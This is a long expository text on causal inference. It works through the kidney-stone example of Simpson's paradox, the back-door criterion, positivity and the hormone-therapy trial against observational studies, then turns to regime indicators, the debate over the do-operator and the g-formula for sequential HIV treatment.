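This is the adjustment for parents from the sprinkler example. Small stones make up 357 of the 700 cases, or 51%, so the calculation is:

open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

If the graph is right, open surgery would have succeeded in 83.3% of cases had all 700 patients received it, and keyhole surgery in 77.9%. The success rate of open surgery is 5.4 percentage points higher than that of keyhole surgery after adjustment, although it is 4.6 points lower in the raw figures.

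Chance also matters with so few patients. If we treat the patients in each cell as a random sample, the 5.4-point lead has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 3.4 points, so a true difference of zero would not be surprising. Keyhole surgery's raw lead is about as uncertain.

### Simpson's paradox

The raw rates average the same four success rates, but they weight them by P(s|x), the mix of stones that each operation actually treated. Only 25% of the open operations were for small stones, compared with 77% of the keyhole operations:

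open surgery: 0.249 × 0.931 + 0.751 × 0.730 = 0.780

keyhole surgery: 0.771 × 0.867 + 0.229 × 0.688 = 0.826

Keyhole surgery looks better overall because it had the easier cases. This kind of reversal, in which one option does better in every group but worse overall, is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. Karl Pearson had described a weaker version in 1899.

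Such a reversal cannot happen between interventional probabilities if the treatment leaves the groups unchanged. Pearl (2011) proves this in *Simpson's Paradox*. If the operation has no effect on stone size, the adjustment averages both operations' success rates with the same weights, P(s), so the operation with the higher rate in each group also has the higher average. Open surgery leads by 6.4 percentage points for small stones and 4.3 for large ones, so its adjusted lead lies between those figures for any mix of stones.

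Gutmann asks which operation to choose when nobody knows the size of the stone. The answer is open surgery, at least if success is all that matters, because it is the better choice for both small and large stones, and not knowing the size doesn't change the stone. Someone who relied on the raw rates would choose keyhole surgery for a stone of unknown size, despite choosing open surgery whenever they knew the size. The statistician Melvin Novick called the same conclusion about another treatment "ridiculous".

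The raw rates still apply when we observe which treatment a patient had rather than choose it. If we learn only that one of these patients had keyhole surgery, the chance that it succeeded is 83%.

### Weighting the patients

We can also reach the adjusted rates by reweighting the patients, as we reweighted the days in the garden:

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(x, y, s)/P(x|s)

Each patient counts 1/P(x|s) times, where P(x|s) is the probability of the operation the patient had, given the size of the stone. This method is called inverse probability weighting.

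Surgeons used the keyhole method for 80 of the 343 large stones, so each of these 80 patients counts 343/80, or about 4.29, times. The 55 successes among them become 235.8. Each keyhole patient with a small stone counts 357/270, or about 1.32, times, so the 234 successes in that group become 309.4. The total is 545.2 successes out of 700, which is 77.9% again.

Because of the weights, some patients affect the result more than others. One more failure among the keyhole patients would lower the keyhole success rate by 0.6 points if the patient had large stones, but by only 0.2 points if the stones were small.

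Making treatment independent of stone size is not enough to reproduce the intervention do(x), which must also preserve the success rate for each combination of size and operation. In *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, Loukas and Chung (2023) look for the distribution closest to the original in which size and treatment are independent, but they preserve the overall success rate for each stone size instead. The two methods therefore give slightly different numbers. In their adjusted table, keyhole surgery fails for 14.0% of small stones, whereas modularity would preserve the recorded figure of 13.3%.

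### The same table with a different graph

The same numbers could fit a hypothetical table whose first row contains patients who had no fever on the day after the operation, and whose second row contains those who had one. In that case, open surgery led to a fever in 263 of 350 cases and keyhole surgery in 80 of 350. If M stands for fever, the graph has arrows X → M, M → Y and X → Y, and the operation X has no parents.

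The joint distribution is P(x) P(m|x) P(y|x, m). Setting the operation removes P(x), and adding up the rest over the two values of M gives

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(y|x, m) P(m|x) = P(y|x)

The treatment has no parents to adjust for, so the formula returns the raw success rates of 78.0% for open surgery and 82.6% for keyhole surgery, which makes keyhole surgery the better choice now. Adjusting for fever would be a mistake, because it would compare patients only with others who had the same fever status and so ignore the benefit of avoiding a fever.

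Pearl makes the same point with a drug trial in which the third variable is either the patient's gender or their blood pressure after treatment. Lindley and Novick had shown in 1981, with an example from agriculture, that opposite decisions can be correct for identical data, so no statistical test can determine which table an analyst should use.

Chambaz, Drouet and Memetea (2020), in *Simpson's paradox, a tale of causality*, count 27 ways of drawing arrows among stone size, operation and success, two of which form a cycle. If we take the recorded proportions as exact, each pair of variables is dependent, with or without conditioning on the third, so any graph with a missing arrow is wrong. That leaves six graphs, one for each order of the three variables, and all six fit the table perfectly. Chambaz and colleagues choose the one with size as a confounder because neither the operation nor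 its result can change how large the stone was beforehand.

### The back-door criterion

In a larger graph, an analyst may not have measured every parent of the treatment, and may have measured many other things. Pearl's 1995 paper gives a general rule for choosing what to adjust for, the back-door criterion. A set of variables Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
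- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Paths of the second kind are called back-door paths. If both conditions hold, then

P(y|do(x)) = ∑ P(y|x, z) P(z)

To see why, we can add the variable F from the sprinkler example. F records whether somebody intervened and has one arrow, into X. By the first condition, setting X does not affect Z, so the weights are the ordinary P(z). By the second condition, F carries no further information about Y once we know X and Z. If a path from F leaves X along an outgoing arrow, knowing X blocks it. If it leaves X backwards along another incoming arrow, it continues along a back-door path, which Z blocks. The success rate given x and z is therefore the same whether somebody set X or observed it.

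The parents of X always satisfy the criterion, provided Y is not one of them, but other sets may too. In the garden, the only back-door path from the sprinkler to the grass is sprinkler ← sky → rain → grass. Either the sky or rain blocks it, and adjusting for rain gives the same 0.945 as before. Someone with records of rainfall but not of cloud could still predict the effect of the sprinkler.

Adjusting for a variable can introduce an error even if the variable was recorded before the treatment. Suppose the records show which patients had an extra scan before the operation. One clinic orders many scans and tends to refer its patients for open surgery. Frail patients also get more scans, and their operations succeed less often. The path operation ← clinic → scan ← frailty → success is blocked at the scan, just as the bell blocks the path between the two coins. Adjusting for the scan alone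 would open it. Pearl includes a graph in which the third variable may come before the treatment and the combined table is still the right one.

### Was stone size the only common cause?

The 83.3% figure is correct only if stone size blocks every back-door path between the operation and success. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the kidney data do not come from a randomised trial, so other common causes are possible. Chambaz and colleagues mention the patient's age. Bottou suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could affect both the choice of operation and its quality.

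Doctors matching the operation to the stone can be only part of the reason why the two groups differed, because the open operations took place in 1972–80 and the keyhole operations in 1980–85. A surgeon in 1975 could not have chosen keyhole surgery for a small stone. The period largely determined the operation, and it may also have changed the mix of patients. A profile published by BAUS, the British Association of Urological Surgeons, describes a vast increase in referrals as news of the keyhole method spread.

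If the period affected success only through stone size and the choice of operation, the adjusted rates are still correct. The back-door path is then operation ← period → size → success, and adjusting for size blocks it even if size is not a parent of the operation. But imaging, anaesthesia or aftercare may also have improved between the 1970s and the 1980s. Then the graph has an arrow directly from period to success, and adjusting for size leaves the path operation ← period → success open. Better care in the later period would have made keyhole surgery look better than it was, so open surgery's true lead would be larger than 5.4 points.

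Experience with the new method had the opposite effect. Wickham (1984), who also co-wrote the 1986 study, described the first 350 keyhole cases at one of the London hospitals in *Percutaneous and Extracorporeal Management of Renal Calculi*. The success rate rose from 60% in the first group of 50 patients to 98% in the fourth. It dipped when the surgeons took on harder cases, then returned to 97–98%. Wickham already considered open stone surgery "quite dead". These figures are not strictly comparable with those of Charig and colleagues, because Wickham counted a case as a success only if the kidney was completely cleared. Even so, they suggest that the keyhole rates in the table average over beginners and experts, and that a hospital with an experienced team could have expected better results than 77.9%.

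### Positivity

If we add the period to the graph, adjusting for it requires the success rate of keyhole operations in the 1970s. We cannot estimate that rate because the records contain no keyhole operations from that decade.

The positivity condition rules this out. It requires every treatment being compared to have a non-zero chance of being given for every combination of the parents' values that occurs in the population. More records from the same hospitals would not help, because nobody was performing the operation. An analyst could compare only patients from around 1980, when surgeons used both methods, or assume that success rates from the 1980s also apply to the 1970s. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the condition overlap and covers both approaches, trimming the population and modelling the outcome.

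The table by stone size has no empty cells only because it combines several open operations. Loukas and Chung list the original data by procedure. Operations on the kidney itself account for 44 of the 87 small-stone cases and all 263 large-stone cases. The other 43 small-stone cases were ureterolithotomies, which remove a stone from the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. No large stones were treated this way, and all 43 operations succeeded.

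Suppose we want the success rate if all 700 patients had a ureterolithotomy. The operation succeeded in all 43 patients who had it, but they all had small stones. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 51%, if the operation always failed on large stones, to 100%, if it always worked. Inverse probability weighting can hide this lack of data. It gives the 43 patients a total weight of 357. Dividing the weighted successes by 700 gives 51%, and dividing them by the total weight gives 100%. Either way, the analyst has assumed one of the two extremes for large stones without choosing to.

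Loukas and Chung leave these operations out. Without them, open surgery succeeded for 38 of 44 small stones, or 86.4%, which is no better than the 86.7% for keyhole surgery. The adjusted rates for the remaining 657 patients are 79.4% for open surgery and 77.3% for keyhole surgery. Open surgery's lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.1, and it no longer has the higher success rate for both small and large stones. The stone's location, kidney or ureter, probably belongs in the graph as another parent of the operation.

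### Continuous variables

Stone diameter is continuous, so a division at 2 centimetres is crude. If the large stones removed by open surgery were larger than those removed by keyhole surgery, some confounding remains within that group. Finer divisions would reduce it but leave fewer patients in each cell, and eventually some cells would be empty. In principle, we can use the exact diameter by replacing the sum in the adjustment formula with an integral.

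A continuous treatment, such as the dose of a drug, causes a deeper problem because any exact dose has probability zero, and the joint distribution does not determine probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero. We could change P(y|x) at a single dose to any value without changing the probability of any observable event.

Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, illustrate this with a dose spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 for every dose below 1/2 and 1 for every dose above it. They construct two versions of what would have happened had patients been given exactly 1/2, one where the outcome is almost always 0 and one where it is almost always 1. Both agree with the data and satisfy the usual assumptions, so even unlimited data could not show which is right.

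Gill and Robins solve this by assuming that the conditional distributions change continuously with the dose and with the patient's characteristics. The distribution at an exact dose is then the limit of the distributions in narrower and narrower bands around it. For example, to predict the outcome at 20 milligrams, we could look at patients who received between 19 and 21 milligrams, then between 19.5 and 20.5, and so on. In the example with the jump at 1/2, the bands below and above the dose give different results however narrow they are, and Gill and Robins conclude that nobody should ask what would happen there.

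Positivity must also be restated, because no exact dose would satisfy the old version. However narrow a range we take around the planned dose, doctors must have given a dose in that range to some patients with characteristics close to those in question. Gill and Robins prove that this condition and continuity together give the formula a single value. For that value to be the true effect, the outcomes patients would have had under the planned dose must also vary continuously, and there must be no unmeasured confounding.

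A plan can also draw the dose at random from a range instead of fixing it exactly, which is closer to how a nurse measures out a drug. The plan may use only doses that doctors gave to similar patients, meaning that any set of doses with probability zero in practice must also have probability zero under the plan. The formula then has a single value even without continuity, although proving that this value is the true effect takes further assumptions. If the dose in the example is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome equals 1 with probability 1/2, whatever happens at a dose of exactly 1/2.

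## Hormone therapy: what randomisation replaces

A randomised trial assigns each participant's treatment by chance, so the investigators do not need to know why patients would otherwise have chosen it. As Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) recount in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause reduced the risk of coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%. But in their randomised trial, the women assigned to hormones had slightly more heart disease than the others.

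### The nurses and the trial

The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 female nurses filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use. They received a new one every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 of them after the menopause, of whom 1,258 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease by 1996. Women currently using hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women of the same age who had never used them. Adjusting for smoking, weight, blood pressure and other risk factors raised this to 0.61, mainly because the users were leaner and smoked less. Also adjusting for diet, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64.

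The Women's Health Initiative assigned women at random to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin or a matching placebo. The investigators planned 8.5 years of follow-up, but ended the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the overall risks, which included stroke and breast cancer, exceeded the benefits.

| | Nurses' Health Study | Women's Health Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70,533, followed from the menopause | 16,608, aged 50 to 79 at the start |
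| What determined treatment | the women and their doctors | chance |
| Comparison | current users with women who never used hormones | women assigned to hormones with women assigned to placebo |
| Relative risk of coronary disease, oestrogen plus progestin | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85) | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |

The trial's figure is a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups among women who have not yet had one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The evidence that the tablets cause heart disease is weaker than the evidence against a large benefit. Adjusting for the repeated checks of the data during the trial widens the interval to between 0.97 and 1.60, and the absolute difference was small, at 39 cases per 10,000 women a year against 33.

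### Starting therapy and being on it

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) describes the trial as having refuted the observational claim. Confounding is the obvious possible explanation for the disagreement, since women who choose hormones may look after their health in ways that no questionnaire records. But the two studies also made different comparisons. The trial compared women from the day they started taking the tablets, whereas the nurses' analysis compared women already on hormones with women who had never used them.

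That difference matters because the extra risk in the trial came early. The hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first year, between 1.25 and 1.45 in each of the next four, and 0.70 after that. Among the nurses, women who had used hormones for less than two years contributed only about 15% of current users' follow-up time. Grodstein and colleagues also counted some early heart attacks in the wrong group, because they classified each woman for two years at a time by her latest questionnaire. If a woman started hormones a month after returning one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next, she counted as a non-user.

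The trial's later figures should also be interpreted carefully, because by the sixth year the women still free of heart disease were no longer a random sample of those assigned to each group. If the hormones had caused susceptible women to have heart attacks earlier, fewer of these women would remain in the hormone group, and its later rate would be misleadingly low. Manson and colleagues give this as one reason to be cautious about the apparent benefit.

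Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data to answer the trial's question. They treated the cohort as a sequence of trials, each comparing eligible women who started oestrogen plus progestin with eligible women who did not, regardless of what either group did later. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up, so the apparent 36% reduction almost vanished without randomisation.

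Time since the menopause accounted for part of the remaining gap. The ratio was 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) for women within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) for the others. Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could largely explain why the two studies disagreed. The reanalysis shows that confounding is not needed to explain most of the discrepancy, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a fair amount of it, so the nurses' choices may not have been as good as random.

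### Replacing one factor

Let X be the treatment, Y heart disease and Z everything that influences a woman's choice of treatment. Among the nurses, the joint distribution is P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x, z). In a trial, a random draw determines X, so a chosen distribution q(x) replaces P(x|z):

P_q(z, x, y) = P(z) q(x) P(y|x, z)

Here P_q stands for probabilities in the trial. In the Women's Health Initiative, randomisation under q assigned 8,506 of the 16,608 women (51%) to hormones. Such randomisation is a stochastic intervention, which draws the value of X from a distribution instead of fixing it. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Jointly interventional and observational data*, write the truncated factorisation in this form for any number of randomised variables, replacing each variable's old factor with its new distribution.

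For a general DAG in which only X is randomised,

P_q(v₁, …, vₙ) = q(x) ∏ P(vᵢ|paᵢ), taken over every variable except X

The product on the right is the truncated factorisation for the atomic intervention do(x), so this is q(x) P(v₁, …, vₙ|do(x)). Adding up over every variable except X and Y gives

P_q(x, y) = q(x) P(y|do(x))

Adding up over y as well gives P_q(x) = q(x), because the probabilities P(y|do(x)) sum to one. If q(x) is positive, we can divide the first result by the second:

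P_q(y|x) = P(y|do(x))

In a trial, then, ordinary conditioning gives the effect of the intervention. Adding up P_q(x, y) over x instead gives the overall outcome:

P_q(y) = ∑ q(x) P(y|do(x))

This is the average of the atomic results, weighted by q. In the trial, 188 of the 8,506 women assigned to hormones developed coronary disease (2.21%), as did 147 of the 8,102 assigned to placebo (1.81%). The weighted average is 0.512 × 2.21 + 0.488 × 1.81 = 2.02%, which matches the 335 cases among all 16,608 women. If the investigators had assigned three quarters of the women to hormones, we would expect an overall rate of 2.11%, with the rate in each group unchanged.

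A trial can directly estimate the effect of a treatment x only if q(x) is positive. The Women's Health Initiative tested one combination of hormones at one dose, so q was zero for every other preparation, and the results are not direct evidence of their effects.

The proof does not require anyone to measure Z, or even to know what it contains. Adjusting for parents works only if the analyst has recorded the right variables, but a random draw has no parents among the women's characteristics to record. However, randomisation balances the groups only on average. In this trial, 1.1% of the hormone group and 1.5% of the placebo group had already had surgery or another procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Manson and colleagues adjusted for this chance difference.

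Randomisation also leaves P(y|x, z) in place. But if women knew which tablet they were taking, they might change their diet or see their doctor more often. The placebo hides this from them, which helps keep the remaining mechanisms the same in both groups.

### The population that stays behind

The factor P(z) does not change either, so a trial's result depends on who takes part. The women in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 years old on average, and many were long past the menopause. Manson and colleagues give these rates of coronary disease, as cases per 10,000 women a year:

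| Years since menopause | Hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 19 | 22 |
| 10 to 19 | 38 | 32 |
| 20 or more | 75 | 46 |

The effect of hormones differed between the rows, but the differences were not statistically significant and could be due to chance. Suppose for illustration that the rates are exact. In a population with 40%, 40% and 20% of women in the three rows, roughly the trial's own mix, setting everyone's treatment to hormones gives a rate of 37.8 and setting it to placebo gives 30.8, a ratio of 1.23. If 80% of the women were in the first row and 20% in the second, the rates would be 22.8 and 24.0, a ratio of 0.95. Perfectly run trials in these two populations could therefore show opposite effects of hormones on average risk.

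The review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* uses the term "timing hypothesis" for the idea that the effect depends on when treatment starts. The hypothesis came largely from analyses of subgroups like these.

### When the new mechanism depends on other variables

A doctor would rarely hand out hormones by lottery. A guideline might instead recommend them only to women within ten years of the menopause. To predict its effect, we replace P(x|pa) with a new conditional distribution q(x|z), where z now stands for the variables that the guideline uses:

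P_q(v₁, …, vₙ) = q(x|z) ∏ P(vᵢ|paᵢ), taken over every variable except X

*Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) defines an intervention in this general way, as a new set of parents for X and a new conditional distribution. In the graph, arrows from the new parents replace the old arrows into X. The new parents cannot be descendants of X, or the graph would contain a cycle. An atomic intervention and a coin toss are the special cases in which the new set of parents is empty.

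The overall outcome under such a rule is

P_q(y) = ∑ P(z) q(x|z) P(y|do(x), z)

where the sum runs over both x and z. With the rates above and the mix of 40%, 40% and 20%, the guideline gives 0.4 × 19 + 0.4 × 32 + 0.2 × 46 = 29.6 cases per 10,000 women a year. That is slightly fewer than the 30.8 with no treatment at all and far fewer than the 37.8 with treatment for everyone.

Comparing treated with untreated women under such a rule no longer gives P(y|do(x)), because the rule creates confounding. Suppose a trial assigns hormones to 80% of women in the first row, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. Most of the treated women are then recently menopausal. The rate is 29.8 among treated women and 35.3 among untreated women, so hormones look protective, although giving them to everyone would raise the rate from 30.8 to 37.8. The investigators can correct this by adjustment or inverse probability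 weighting, which is easy here because they chose q(x|z) and so know it exactly.

Other interventions only shift the existing mechanism. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of a health department that recommends higher doses of aspirin for headaches. People would still take more for a bad headache than for a mild one, but they would take more for both than before. If everyone took 100 milligrams more than they otherwise would, the probability of a 400-milligram dose at a given severity would be the old probability of a 300-milligram dose at that severity.

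Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of the women in the table's three rows take hormones, and a campaign halves each figure. The predicted rate falls only from 31.4 to 31.1, because most of the women who stop are recently menopausal, and in the table those women do slightly better on hormones.

Predicting such a shift can require less data than predicting do(x) for everybody. Halving the use of a treatment gives it only to kinds of patients who already received it, so positivity is not a problem for the treated. But the new mechanism must depend only on the variables in z. If the campaign mainly reaches women who exercise more, and z does not include exercise, the women who continue treatment will be less healthy than the old users with the same z, and the forecast for them will be too optimistic.

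### Assigned to therapy and taking it

Many women in the trial did not follow their assignment. At some point, 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets. By the sixth year, 10.7% of the placebo group had started hormones through their own doctors. The investigators had randomised the assignment, A, but the treatment taken, T, still depended on the women.

The graph has arrows A → T → Y. It also needs a variable U, with arrows into both T and Y, for frailty, habits and other common causes of taking tablets and developing heart disease. Randomisation replaced the factor for A but left the factor for T unchanged. The hazard ratio of 1.24 compares do(assigned to hormones) with do(assigned to placebo), whatever tablets the women then took. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison.

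Comparing the women by what they took would bring confounding back. According to *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, people who take a placebo more faithfully have lower rates of cardiovascular disease and death. A placebo has no active ingredient, so something about these people probably explains much of the difference.

Suppose a trial has 10,000 women, and 40% of each group stop their assigned treatment immediately. The women who stop have a higher risk for other reasons.

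| Cases of heart disease | Assigned to hormones | Assigned to placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Women who keep taking the tablets | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Women who stop at once | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| All | 190 of 5,000 (3.8%) | 160 of 5,000 (3.2%) |

Assignment to hormones raises the risk by 0.6 percentage points. When the women are grouped by what they took, the risk is 3.0% for those on hormones and 3.7% (260 of 7,000) for everyone else, so a harmful drug looks beneficial. If the same kinds of women keep to their treatment in both assigned groups, the top row shows the drug's effect on them, an increase of one percentage point.

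Even this ideal trial doesn't determine P(y|do(takes hormones)) for all women, because those who stop at once never take the drug for long. If the drug had no effect on them, the overall risk with everyone on hormones would be 3.8%. If it raised their risk by one percentage point too, the overall risk would be 4.2%.

Manson and colleagues tried to answer the second question by dropping each woman from the analysis six months after she stopped taking her tablets or started other hormones. The hazard ratio rose from 1.24 to 1.50 (1.14 to 1.97). They warn that this is a better estimate of the drug's effect only if stopping was unrelated to the risk of heart disease. In the graph, adherence is a common effect of the assignment and U, so selecting the women who persist can open the path A → adherence ← U → Y. For example, if side effects make frail women stop taking the hormones while frail women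 on placebo continue, the women who persist on hormones will be healthier on average than those who persist on placebo.

Hernán and colleagues instead used inverse probability weighting, so that women who kept to their treatment also represented similar women who had not. In the nurses' data, this raised the hazard ratio for the first two years from 1.42 to 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) and hardly changed the ratio for the whole follow-up. The method requires records of the common causes of adherence and heart disease. Estimating the effect of taking a drug therefore requires much the same assumptions with a trial as with hospital records. Because women stop at different times, a full analysis has to consider treatment rules over time.

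Which effect is more useful depends on the decision. A health service deciding whether to recommend hormones might prefer the effect of assignment, if its patients would stop taking them about as often as the women in the trial did. A woman who intends to take every tablet would want the effect of taking them.

### A variable for the regime

The proof about the sprinkler added a variable F to record whether somebody had intervened. The same device, which Pearl used in 1993 and the statistician Philip Dawid later made central to a theory of causality, covers every intervention in this section. F is an extra parent of X, called a regime indicator, and its value selects the mechanism for X:

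- if F = idle, X follows its usual mechanism P(x|pa)
- if F = do(1), X equals 1 with certainty
- if F = random, X follows q(x)

Other values of F can represent guidelines and campaigns. In this larger model, P(y|do(x)) is the ordinary conditional probability P(y|F = do(x)). Finding a woman on hormones is the event that F = idle and X = 1, and putting her on hormones is the event that F = do(1). The probability of y given each event can differ because the events are different.

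The causal assumptions become statements that F makes no difference. For the hormone example, with Z containing every common cause of treatment and heart disease, there are two:

P(z|F = do(x)) = P(z|F = idle)

P(y|x, z, F = do(x)) = P(y|x, z, F = idle)

The first equation means that setting the treatment does not change the mix of women. The second means that a woman's risk, given her treatment and characteristics, is the same whether she chose the treatment or someone else chose it for her. Together, the two equations give the adjustment formula, as in the argument for the back-door criterion. This derivation does not use the do-operator.

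F need not be random, so nobody has to specify the probability that a trial takes place. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explain that in Dawid's theory F labels a set of separate distributions, one for each regime. The assumptions equate parts of one distribution with parts of another, and an experimenter who can observe both regimes can check them. Richardson and Robins consider this an advantage over structural equations with independent disturbances, because no randomised experiment on the observed variables can fully test that independence.

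Dawid's later version adds a variable for the treatment a person would have received without any intervention. Suppose investigators ask each woman, before randomising her, which treatment she plans to take. Among women who planned to take hormones, those assigned to hormones should fare the same as similar women left to choose for themselves. If they do worse, being assigned the treatment has an effect of its own. Comparing the women assigned to hormones with those who had the same plan but were assigned to placebo gives the effect of hormones on women who would choose to use them. In contrast, do(x) deletes the equation for X, so the model no longer represents what the woman would have chosen.

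A similar device appears in economics. In Schenone's *Causality* (2017), a decision-maker chooses a policy that, for each variable, either sets its value or leaves it to nature. Education is a cause of earnings if two policies that set different levels of education, while holding everything else fixed, lead to different beliefs about earnings. Schenone derives a graph from axioms about rational choice rather than starting from one.

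### Does the do-operator add to probability theory?

If a regime indicator can express interventions, new notation may be unnecessary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote Pearl as insisting that "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator". They also quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who was baffled that Pearl's school kept complicating statistical problems with causal structure.

The two graphs for the alarm clock showed that the joint distribution of the observed variables does not determine what an intervention would do. Nobody in the dispute denies this. Pearl infers from it that a causal question needs a vocabulary that distinguishes influence from association, and that conditional probability, applied to the observed variables, does not provide one.

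Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that a probability model can include unobserved variables. In their example, Z is the initial severity of a headache, T is the dose of aspirin and Y is how long the headache lasts. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. With the illustrative values they use, their equations imply that people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about 55% longer on average, although assigning somebody twice the dose would halve the duration.

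To get the right answer without do, they write down two sets of variables. Z, T and Y describe people who chose their own dose, while Z*, T* and Y* describe a hypothetical group whose dose somebody else sets. Both groups share the unknown parameters θ, such as the strength of aspirin. Given θ, the distribution for the second group is

p(z*|θ) q(t*) p(y*|z*, t*, θ)

and the distribution for the first has the usual factor p(t|z, θ) in place of q(t*). An analyst then uses the survey of the first group to learn about θ and predicts Y* from the result. Every step is ordinary conditioning in one joint distribution. On this view, the do-operator is a convenient shorthand for building the second half of the model from the first, and they do not propose to abolish it.

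They also see practical advantages in writing out both halves. If data from a trial become available, the analyst adds them to the same model and estimates θ from both sources. The approach also works for models that no DAG can represent, such as some computer simulations.

They are right on the formal point, and Pearl's own use of F in 1993 supports them. Much of the quarrel is over what "statistical" means. Statistics can answer causal questions if the word covers any use of probability, but not if it covers only associations among observed variables. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that Pearl later contrasted associational and causal concepts, a distinction they find clearer.

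Both approaches require us to assume which factors stay the same from one setting to the other. In the aspirin model, we assume that the severity of headaches and the response to a given dose at a given severity stay the same. With a causal graph and modularity, we make the same assumptions for interventions on every other variable too, so one graph was enough for the garden's 81 distributions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out a drawback of the shorthand. Graphs that imply the same independencies are no longer interchangeable once the analyst derives interventions from them, so the analyst must defend the assumed direction of each arrow.

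Writing out both settings doesn't prevent mistakes either. Suppose Z also includes the level of prostaglandins (substances involved in pain), measured after the dose. An analyst who carries over all of P(z) unchanged assumes that aspirin cannot alter that level, and so leaves out the main way it relieves a headache. The analyst could not detect this mistake, or a missing common cause, from the survey data.

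Anyone who combines the nurses and the trial in a single model faces the same choice. If the two settings share P(y|x), the risk among users and non-users, one number has to fit both 0.64 and 1.24. The analyst could instead let the mix of women and the choice of treatment differ between the settings, and share only the risk given treatment, time since menopause and time since starting. The reanalysis by Hernán and colleagues favours this second model, which an analyst could write equally well with or without the do-operator.

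## HIV treatment: intervening at several points in time

Some treatments involve a series of decisions, and the results of one decision influence the next. People with HIV may take drugs for decades, and their doctors regularly check the CD4 count, which measures the blood concentration of an immune cell that the virus destroys. A low count prompts doctors to start treatment, and treatment raises later counts. To predict the effect of a whole course of treatment, we have to set several variables, one for each treatment decision, and account for how the patient changes between decisions.

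### Removing several factors

Let X now stand for a set of variables and x for a chosen value of each. For values v₁, …, vₙ that agree with x, the truncated factorisation becomes

P(v₁, …, vₙ|do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ|paᵢ), taken over every variable outside X

*Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012) also calls this an atomic intervention, since every variable in the set gets a fixed value.

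Suppose doctors make two treatment decisions. A₀ is early treatment, L₁ is the CD4 count a month later (1 if low, 0 if high), A₁ is late treatment, and Y is the patient's health at the end. In order of time, the joint distribution is

P(a₀, l, a₁, y) = P(a₀) P(l|a₀) P(a₁|a₀, l) P(y|a₀, l, a₁)

Setting both treatments removes P(a₀) and P(a₁|a₀, l). The factor for the count stays, because nobody sets the count. Adding up over its two values gives

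P(y|do(a₀, a₁)) = ∑ P(l|a₀) P(y|a₀, l, a₁)

The adjustment formula for kidney stones used the weights P(s), the mix of stones among all patients. Here the weights are P(l|a₀), because early treatment changes the later count, so the weights for each plan must match the mix of counts that the plan would produce.

This is the two-treatment case of the g-formula, which Robins published in 1986. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that he trained as a physician and testified in workers' compensation cases about whether workplace chemicals had caused an illness or death. Exposure at work raises the same problem as HIV treatment, because workers whose health declines often leave the job, which ends their exposure.

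Robins viewed a trial with two randomised treatments as five trials. The first assigns early treatment and gives P(l|a₀). Each of the other four assigns late treatment to patients with the same early treatment and the same count, and together they give P(y|a₀, l, a₁). The g-formula combines these probabilities.

### A treatment that has no effect

*Causal Inference: What If* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) describes a hypothetical trial with 32,000 patients. The investigators assign early treatment by coin toss. A month later, they assign late treatment with probability 0.4 if a patient's count is high and 0.8 if it is low. Higher values of Y mean better health.

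| Early treatment | CD4 count | Patients without late treatment | Patients with late treatment | Mean Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 2,400 | 1,600 | 84 |
| No | Low | 2,400 | 9,600 | 52 |
| Yes | High | 4,800 | 3,200 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 1,600 | 6,400 | 44 |

Each row has a single mean because late treatment makes no difference within it. The count is low in 12,000 of the 16,000 patients without early treatment (75%) and in 8,000 of the 16,000 with it (50%). The g-formula gives

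no early treatment: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

early treatment: 0.50 × 76 + 0.50 × 44 = 60

These results hold with or without late treatment, so all four joint interventions give a mean of 60. Treatment improves the count but not the patient's final health.

This is possible because the count is only a sign of damage to the immune system. In Hernán and Robins's graph, that damage is an unmeasured variable U, with arrows into both the count L₁ and the final outcome Y. The only other arrows are A₀ → L₁ and L₁ → A₁, so no arrow leads to Y from either treatment or from the count.

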